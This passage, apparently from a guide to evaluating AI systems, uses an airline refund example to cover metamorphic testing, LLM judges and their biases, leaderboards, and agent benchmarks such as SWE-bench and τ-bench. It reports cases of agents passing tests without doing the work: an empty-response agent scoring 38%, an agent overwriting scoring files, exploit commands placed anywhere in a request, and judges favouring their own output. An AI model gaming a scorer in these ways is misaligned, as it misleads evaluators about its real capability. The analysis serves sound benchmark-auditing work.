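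Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders had known of the problem since September 2024. The leaders raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained about the loss of leads, and the leaders reversed the change a month later. The drop in matches doesn't measure how much useful evidence the police lost, because the figures include both correct and incorrect matches. Judging the trade-off would require precision and recall for each group at both thresholds. The Home Office says that trained officers review the results before anyone acts on them and that it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

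### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers can have the same held-out score and still perform differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

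The same happened with calibration. Two classifiers for eye disease that again differed only in their seed had almost identical calibration curves for the four types of camera used in training and clearly different ones for a fifth. D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well and testing on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal how they differ.

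These experiments date from 2020, but newer models differ in similar ways. On the ImageNet photographs that Volkov and colleagues gave a single label, SigLIP scored 88.5% and EffNetV2 scored 88.8%. On the 284 of those images that can be classified only by reading text in the picture, SigLIP scored 95.4% and EffNetV2 scored 82.0%. SigLIP learned from images paired with text, which probably explains its advantage. This difference would matter to a shop that wants to sort photographs of packaged goods, but it doesn't show in the overall scores.

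The airline could face the same choice between two classifiers with 94% accuracy, one of which just looks for the word "refund". If the test set can't expose that shortcut, the difference will show only when passengers start using a web form that omits the word.

### Checklists and edited inputs

To catch such differences, testers can write tests for particular behaviours. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList, which borrows from ordinary software testing. The tester lists abilities the classifier should have, such as coping with typos, names and negation, and writes three types of test for them where possible:

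- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels. "Please refund my ticket" is a refund request.
- An invariance test makes a harmless change and expects the same label. Replacing Lisbon with Madrid shouldn't matter.
- A directional test makes a meaningful change and expects the output to move in a particular way. Adding "I don't want a refund, just another flight" should lower the refund score.

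Ribeiro and colleagues applied their CheckList method to commercial classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, using tweets sent to airlines. Changing only a place name altered the answer of Google's classifier in 20.8% of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's classifiers each failed at least 90% of the time. In a separate user study, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

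Small classifiers still mishandle negation. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) edited about 200 reviews to test a classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact language model. The classifier's answer stayed the same for every synonym replacement and for 98.5% of the typos. Inserting a negation should have reversed the answer, but did so only 28.5% of the time. Simple rules produced the edits, so some of the inserted negations may not have reversed the review's meaning, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

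Invariance and directional tests are examples of metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. A metamorphic test checks that when two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs are related as they must be. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of squaring, where a number and its negative must produce the same result, whatever that result is. In an invariance test, the inputs have the same meaning and the outputs must be equal.

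Invariance tests don't require labels. The airline can take yesterday's emails, swap the city names and count how often the classifier's answer changes. But a classifier can be consistent and still be wrong. The classifier that never flags anything passes every invariance test, so these tests can only supplement the labelled ones.

Metamorphic tests also depend on edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 561,000 such tests on three language models, and 18% reported a failure. When they checked 937 of the reported failures by hand, only about 60% were genuine.

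Chen and Besenk (2026) give a starker example in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. They deleted the word that most influenced how a DistilBERT classifier labelled a film review, and the label changed in 17.57% of cases. But deleting "boring" from "a boring film" removes the opinion, so a changed label there is not an error. When they counted only edits that an automatic check accepted as fluent and unchanged in meaning, the figure was 1.71%. The true failure rate is probably somewhat higher, because human judges thought the original label was still right for many of the edits the check had rejected for changed meaning. The airline should have an employee read a sample of its edited emails before it counts a changed label as a fault.

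## Scoring free-form text

Draft replies have no answer key like the one for the classifier's emails. Suppose the airline's language model writes two drafts to the passenger who wants her 240 euros back:

- The polite draft: "I'm so sorry about your cancelled flight, and thank you for your patience. We will refund 240 euros to your card within two days."
- The plain draft: "You'll get your 240 euros back in two weeks at most."

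The policy gives the airline fourteen days to pay, so the polite draft makes a promise the airline may well break. The plain draft is curt but correct. The airline would rather send the plain draft, but several common scoring methods rank the polite one higher.

### Questions with one right answer

Instead of requesting a letter, testers can avoid the problem by asking a multiple-choice question, such as "How long does the airline have to pay a refund: (A) 2 days, (B) 7 days, (C) 14 days or (D) 30 days?" A program can score the answer by comparing it with the answer key. The result shows whether the model can recognize the right deadline. The same model might correctly choose C and still write "two days" in a letter, so the airline can learn little about the model's drafts from a high score on such questions.

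Guessing also raises the score. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A model that can answer 60% of the questions will therefore score about 70%.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in five languages and found a pronounced effect in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. It found almost no effect in models that reason at length before answering. An airline that uses a small, cheap model should shuffle the options and ask again.

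Unlike multiple choice, exact matching gives the model no list of options to guess from, but it marks "two weeks" wrong if the answer key has "14 days". Testers can add acceptable variants to the key for dates and amounts, but not for a whole letter, which can be worded in too many ways to list.

### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

Plain accuracy gives zero for a wrong answer and zero for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A penalty for wrong answers changes that. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining to answer scores 0. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, answering raises the expected score when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If the airline wants the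 model to state a deadline only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, the penalty has to be 9 points.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, separates the two kinds of failure. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

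The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives a false answer to 6% of all questions, which is nearly the same as the 5.5% for a model that knows half the answers and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

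For the airline, the rate matters most when a passenger asks about something the policy doesn't cover. A model that rarely gives an answer such as "I don't know" will probably make up a rule, and the employee who checks the draft may not notice.

### Counting words shared with a reference answer

Before language models could act as judges, researchers scored text by comparing its words with a human-written reference answer. The two best-known measures date from the early 2000s. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how much of the new text also appears in the reference. It counts matching runs of one to four words, combines the four shares and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE was developed for summaries, and its basic version measures how much of the reference appears in the new text.

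Suppose an employee's reference answer is "We will refund 240 euros to your card within fourteen days." The polite draft contains ten of its eleven words, missing only "fourteen", so its ROUGE score for single words is 91%. The plain draft shares only "your", "240" and "euros", and scores 27%. BLEU gives the polite draft about 0.34 out of 1 and the plain draft zero, because the plain draft has no run of three words in common with the reference. Both measures rank the drafts in the wrong order because they compare wording, so a wrong deadline lowers the score far less than a correct paraphrase does.

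*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such measures proved inadequate for generated text because they don't recognise different wordings of the same meaning. Researchers then developed measures such as BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context. This helps to match "two weeks" with "fourteen days", but it may not help much to distinguish "two days" from "fourteen days", which are close in meaning except for the length of time, the detail that matters here.

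### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can assess the draft against the passenger's email and the refund policy without a reference answer. It can also recognise that "two weeks" and "fourteen days" mean the same thing.

The judge's verdict depends on the information in its prompt and the question the tester asks. Without the policy in its prompt, the judge can't detect that two days is wrong, so it scores the polite draft highly. If the tester asks only "Is this a good reply?", the judge has to weigh warmth against accuracy with no information about which matters more to the airline. Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague criteria lead to inconsistent judgements.

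Asking for separate verdicts on policy and tone helps, because people may prefer different replies on different criteria. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of replies on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotators preferred one reply on one criterion and the other on another. The airline can still collect all the verdicts in a single request. Asking the judge about each criterion separately made little difference on average, and it lowered every judge's performance when the judge also had to write out its reasons.

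A judge's written reasons don't show that its verdict is right, either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges often wrote explanations that supported their own verdicts even when those verdicts disagreed with human ones. Asking for reasons also didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to people's. An engineer who trusts a judge after reading a few sensible explanations has checked only that it is consistent with itself.

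A model used as a judge may also be withdrawn. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), about a benchmark for AI systems that do scientific work, reports that the models used to score two of its tests were deprecated, so Ai2 switched to newer ones from the same families. A new judge may be stricter or more lenient, so to compare this year's drafts with last year's, the airline would have to keep the old drafts and score them again with the new judge.

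### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric breaks "good" down into statements that a judge can check one at a time. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, does this for 5,000 conversations, using criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful or mistaken content. An LLM judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total.

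A refund rubric could work the same way:

| Criterion | Points | Polite draft | Plain draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount, 240 euros | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States the fourteen-day deadline | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Apologises for the cancellation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Promises the money sooner than the policy does | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total, out of 10 | | 0 | 8 |

The weights matter as much as the criteria. If the airline gave one point for each of the three good features and no penalty for the false promise, both drafts would score two out of three. Somebody at the airline has to decide that a wrong deadline is worse than a missing apology, because no calculation can supply the right weights.

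A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of. A draft that met every criterion above but included another passenger's booking number would still get full marks. The judge can also score any criterion incorrectly. The one described earlier accepted about one in ten missing elements.

### Pairwise preference

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to give either a mark. Chatbot Arena, a public website, is built on this. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

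win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A 100-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 10-point gap gives 51.4%, so a model can rank several places above another even though voters prefer it only slightly more often. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave the win rates unchanged. The ratings therefore don't measure absolute quality, and two models that both write terrible letters can be 100 points apart.

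The formula also assumes that one scale can describe all the models. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This prediction can fail if, for example, one model is strong on code and another on letters, and visitors ask about different things.

Visitors would probably vote for the polite one of the airline's two drafts, because it offers the money sooner and those who haven't read the policy have no reason to doubt it. A preference vote measures what readers like when they read a reply. It would take a trial with real passengers to learn how they feel on the third day.

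Ratings can also mislead if some companies get more attempts than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let a few large companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which a company can use to train its models to suit voters' tastes.

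The site's operators disputed some of the paper's figures, including its count of votes for open models. They said that any company could submit versions for testing and that the leaderboard listed only publicly available models. They argued that a company that releases the version people liked best has simply found a model people prefer.

The operators' last point holds if the versions really differ, but every rating includes some random error. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Rating the released model only on new votes, without those from private testing, removes that error but not the advantage of having more votes to train on.

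### Checking a judge against people

Suppose employees read 100 drafts to check an LLM judge, and pass 80 of them. The judge passes 90, and the counts come out like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Employees fail | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the employees agree on 82 drafts, which sounds good. But a judge that passed everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two scorers would reach by chance if each kept to its own pass rate:

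κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

By chance, the judge and the employees would both pass a draft 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 74%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows that the judge caught only six of the 20 drafts that the employees rejected.

Real judges show the same pattern. In the PRIMEAPE study, people could choose either reply or call a tie, and 94.6% of their verdicts on safety were ties. Averaged over all criteria and languages, the best of twelve judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for always giving the most common verdict. On macro-F1, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight, the judge scored 49.4% and the fixed answer 28.3%. So the judge had learned something about quality,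 but far less than you would think from the 68.8% agreement. A majority vote among several judges didn't beat the best single judge.

Those twelve judges are from 2025 or earlier. Some of the disagreement may come from the human annotators, who called a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French pairs. A difference that large probably reflects how the annotators used the tie option as well as how the replies read. A judge that applied one standard to every language could not match both groups.

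The airline therefore also needs to measure how often two employees agree with each other. If they agree on 85% of drafts, a judge that agrees with them on 82% is about as good as another employee. If they agree on 98%, the same judge is poor. If they agree on only 60%, the airline should rewrite its criteria before it tests any judge. The airline also has to keep checking the judge after launch. According to Anthropic, Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, moved from manual grading to LLM judges but still periodically compares their grades with people's.

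### When experts barely agree

Free-form text is hardest to score when nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Because proposals have no answer key, it uses the preferences of ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field.

The researchers first scored 135 model-written proposals independently, with four researchers assigned to each group of proposals. Two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence and still near chance otherwise.

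In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Others were differences in judgment, with 23% coming from different expectations about what would work and 21% from how the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility. The airline's employees would disagree for both kinds of reasons. One may overlook the words "two days", which a short discussion would fix, while two others may never agree on how much apology is too much.

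The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time, which the study uses as the human baseline for the models. A stricter method, which uses only pairs that a single other researcher had scored in full, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

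The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at low effort. The other models' scores were within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The scores are precise enough to place Fable 5 below the researchers, but not to rank the models against one another.

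Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, such as "What research would help us anticipate new attacks?", even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done badly on the 18 whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A judge of refund letters could make a similar mistake by preferring the draft that gives the passenger what she asked for over the one that follows the policy.

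A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not, and that before the discussion the researchers agreed with each other no more often than chance. One of the study's authors accepted both points and said a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The author still defended giving each model more time to reason instead of having models debate each other. The narrower conclusion is the right one, because the 77% describes selected judgements by people who had talked them over. A single researcher working alone might do no better than Fable 5.

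In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck, or the model may rely on some feature that the researchers count against a proposal.

### Position, length and the judge's own style

Some of an LLM judge's errors depend on a text's position, its length or the model that wrote it. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and asked four LLM judges to pick the better summary in each pair. They showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The order can't change which summary is better, so a judge that picks the same position both times must be wrong once.

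Swapping the order of the two summaries changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Random verdicts would change in 50% of pairs. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. The summaries were hard to tell apart because Zarei and colleagues had made them equal in length and their content was already similar, so position seems to have decided the verdict. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judge was allowed to answer "equal" and had to reflect on each criterion before giving a verdict.

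Longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* finds reasoning models nearly immune to it on multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents, which have right answers. But all the models in the TASTE study reason before answering, and reversing the order of two proposals still changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The airline should run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses.

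Length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer text may simply contain more. In the summaries study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs when the models wrote freely, and 57% after the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length. It is better to compare the judges' choices with people's. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges chose the longer reply more often than people did. A judge with this bias would wrongly favour the polite draft, which has 24 words, over the plain one, which has 11.

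A judge that ranks its own writing first may be right, so researchers check whether it ranks that writing higher than other judges or people do. In the PRIMEAPE study, judges showed this preference in nine of twelve pairings with a writer from the same model family, most clearly on naturalness and overall quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models judge their own and one another's medical conversations. As a group, the models ranked their own conversations higher than the other judges did, whether the conversations ran to two turns or eight. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference averaged 0.89 places.

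Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference, but only one of their judges had also written summaries, and summaries of equal length in a plain news style leave little room for a model's own style to show. Wider evidence suggests that self-preference is growing. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In the newer models, judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, but their preference for their own answers was stronger than in the original study. Ni and colleagues had worried in 2025 that models acting as judges would validate their own way of writing. An airline choosing between drafting models from two companies should use a judge from a third.

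### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the airline knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the score. Suppose employees' verdicts show that the judge accepts 90% of good drafts (its sensitivity, *s*) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its specificity, *t*). If a share *p* of a model's drafts is really good, the judge passes

*q* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*)

A model with 60% good drafts gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 62%. A model with 80% good drafts gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. The judge has turned a difference of 20 points into one of 14, because it fails some of the better model's good drafts and passes some of the weaker model's bad ones. Solving the equation for *p* recovers the true share:

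*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

For the weaker model, this gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60%, and for the better model (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *s* and *t* add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad drafts equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

The corrected score is less certain than it looks because the airline only has estimates of the judge's error rates. If the employees' sample contained 40 bad drafts, the estimated specificity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The weaker model's share of good drafts would be 53% if the true specificity were 70%, and 65% if it were 90%. The airline would need more human verdicts to narrow that range, since having the judge score another 10,000 drafts would not do so.

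The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model. Suppose two models both write 60% good drafts, but one is from the same model family as the judge, and the judge rejects only 60% of that model's bad drafts instead of 80%. Its pass rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, against 62% for the other model. If the airline corrects both pass rates as if the judge rejected 80% of each model's bad drafts, it gets 71% and 60%. The judge's errors alone created the eight-point gap, and the correction widens it to eleven points.

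To prevent this, employees have to read a sample of drafts from each model and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. They need new samples when an engineer changes the judge or a new prompt changes the drafts. For example, an instruction to sound warmer could make the drafting model write in the style in which the judge overlooks a wrong deadline.

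## Scoring an agent by the result it leaves behind

A program can check whether the refund agent paid the passenger by searching the records for one payment of 240 euros to her card and a booking marked as refunded. This is cheaper and more repeatable than having a judge read letters, but somebody has to specify in advance which end states count as success. SWE-bench (2023) and τ-bench (2024) established this approach, and auditors have since found serious mistakes in both benchmarks.

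### Hidden tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix faults in real software. Each task comes from an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. A trial has four steps:

1. The test harness restores Django's code to its condition just before the programmers fixed it.
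2. The agent receives the code and the text of the issue, and edits the code. It can't see the tests that will score it.
3. The harness runs two sets of tests, which are short programs that use the edited code and check how it behaves. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone. One might submit a username with a line break and expect Django to reject it. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and check that ordinary usernames still work.
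4. The agent succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

The programmers' fix replaced one symbol in each of two lines. An agent could instead look for line breaks in a separate step and still pass, because the tests check how the code behaves. The second set of tests catches an agent that fixes the bug by rejecting every username.

However, the programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to make them accept other correct ones. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task. It published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

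### Comparing databases in τ-bench

τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024, closely resembles a test of the airline's refund agent. Its original version has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each one supplies a database, a policy document, instructions for a simulated customer and an answer key, which lists the tool calls that lead to the right result. The harness makes those calls on a fresh copy of the database to produce the expected end state. It then lets the agent talk to the simulated customer while working on another fresh copy. After the conversation, it compares the two databases. In some tasks, the agent's messages must also contain a particular piece of text, such as an amount.

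*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls this final-state evaluation and points out that agents can reach the right state by many routes. One refund agent may start by checking the fare rules and another by checking the passenger's identity, and both pass if the same 240 euros reaches the same card. The score is only pass or fail, so it doesn't show how long the agent took or how it treated the passenger.

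Comparing the whole database also exposes unwanted changes. If the agent pays the refund but cancels the passenger's return flight by mistake, the two databases differ and the trial fails. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every such comparison include the parts of the environment that should stay the same. They found that OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer, checked only the parts relevant to the task, so an agent could finish its task, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

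### Checks for prohibited side effects

Some harmful actions leave no mark on the database. If the refund agent opens another passenger's booking and reads out her address, every record is still correct afterwards. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, therefore combine end-state checks with checks on what the agent did. Their benchmark has 555 tasks in customer service, sales and other business work, and each task lists its own requirements. Three kinds of check cover prohibited behaviour:

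- A protected-state check fails the agent if records outside the task have changed, such as another passenger's booking.
- A forbidden-action check fails it for calling a prohibited tool, even if the tool refuses the call.
- A forbidden-argument check fails it for using somebody else's details in a call, such as another passenger's booking number.

An agent passes a task only if it passes every check listed for that task. In one trial, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its message, tool calls and call order all passed, but it failed the state check because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. A scorer that checked only whether the agent's calls included the expected purchase would have passed the agent.

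Across sixteen systems, the share of tasks passed ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. On tasks with prohibitions, agents respected all of them in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%. So in at least 24% of these trials, the agent did nothing forbidden but missed some other requirement. Agents met every requirement 82.1% of the time on tasks without prohibitions, though those tasks may also be easier in other ways. An agent that did nothing would pass every prohibition check, so these checks are of little use unless the test also requires useful work.

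### Rejecting correct work and accepting incomplete work

A scorer can make an agent look worse than it is by rejecting correct work, look better by accepting incomplete work, or do both at once. Suppose the refund agent properly settles 80 of 100 requests. The scorer allows only a single payment, so it rejects ten correct refunds that the agent paid in two parts, 200 euros for the fare and 40 euros for tax. It also doesn't check other passengers' bookings, so it accepts ten runs in which the agent damaged one. The score matches the true rate of 80%, although 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. If an engineer corrects only the single-payment rule, the score becomes less accurate, rising to 90%.

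The scoring faults in Claude Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench run all lowered its score. The score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed the scoring and loosened the scaffold. The scorer could have accepted any number within a stated tolerance instead of requiring an exact match. For results that vary at random, it could have accepted any number within the range that repeated correct runs produce.

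Scoring faults can also change which model looks better. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told agents in some tasks to reach a stated score, but its scorer required them to exceed it. Models that aimed for the stated score failed, while models that ignored it did better.

The opposite error occurred in a SWE-bench task about seaborn, a charting library, which mishandled missing data. An agent's fix removed missing x values and missing y values separately, so it stopped with an error whenever one column had more gaps than the other. The fix still passed because the hidden test had missing values only in rows that lacked both x and y. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed without resolving the issue in about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks.

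Zhu and colleagues found a larger error of this kind in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into flawed websites. One attack makes the database pause. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had carried it out. Agents could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere in a request, which raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

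It is sometimes unclear whether the scorer or the agent is at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one in the answer key. Anthropic presents this as a success that the test wrongly counted as a failure, but an airline that never meant to allow the loophole might agree that the agent failed.

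### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their two kinds of validity into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025. It covers task validity (whether success at the task matches having the ability being tested), outcome validity (whether the test's verdict matches actual success), and how openly a benchmark's developers report its limits. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

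A benchmark could fail because of a minor or a fatal flaw. Errors in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the scoring files and get 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues also chose popular benchmarks with open code, so their results don't show how common such flaws are among agent tests in general.

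Their best-known example comes from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned an empty response therefore scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. The empty agent would also score 38% on pass^k for any number of trials, because it gives the same response every time. It scored 6% on the retail tasks. A second agent, which printed the entire database, scored higher, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because a few tasks only required certain text to appear in the agent's messages.

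When 19 of 50 tasks call for a refusal, very different agents can get the same overall score. An agent that refuses all 19 but completes only 11 of the other 31 requests scores 60%, and so does one that completes 30 of those 31 but grants all 19 requests it should refuse. The airline should report the two groups separately. It can also require the agent to tell the passenger that her ticket is non-refundable, so that silence no longer counts as a refusal.

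The checklist can also miss problems. Zhu and colleagues credited τ-bench with correct answer keys because its makers had described checking them by hand.

### Corrected answer keys

Five months later, a team at Amazon reported in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) that many of those keys were wrong. They estimated that mistakes in the benchmark had limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task.

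Other keys accepted only one of several good results. In one booking task, the policy allowed either no checked bags or three free ones, but the scorer accepted only a booking with none. The instructions for the simulated customer were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the key accepted only one of them.

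Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They ran three models on both versions of the airline tasks and averaged three runs of each:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 rose 34 points, from last place to first. The gaps between the original scores could have been due to chance, but this rise is too large for that. Some of the rise probably comes from the clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

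The corrections also changed which tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing. In at least three tasks, the old key included no database change even though the customer's request required one, so an agent that did nothing used to pass and now fails. In the task about the delayed flight, the corrected key includes only record lookups, so an agent that does nothing now passes. When the correct response is to refuse, an agent that does nothing will pass any test that scores only the end state, however accurate the test's keys are.

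Sierra adopted many of the corrections in March 2026. Its *𝜏³-Bench* credits Amazon's audit and contributions from Anthropic, among others, and the project's code page, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes. Princeton University's agent leaderboard drops faulty tasks instead of fixing them. Its *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* uses only the other 26. Scores on the original airline tasks are now mostly of historical interest.

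### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

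In results published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI judged 59.4% of these tasks to have faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It sorted the faults into three groups:

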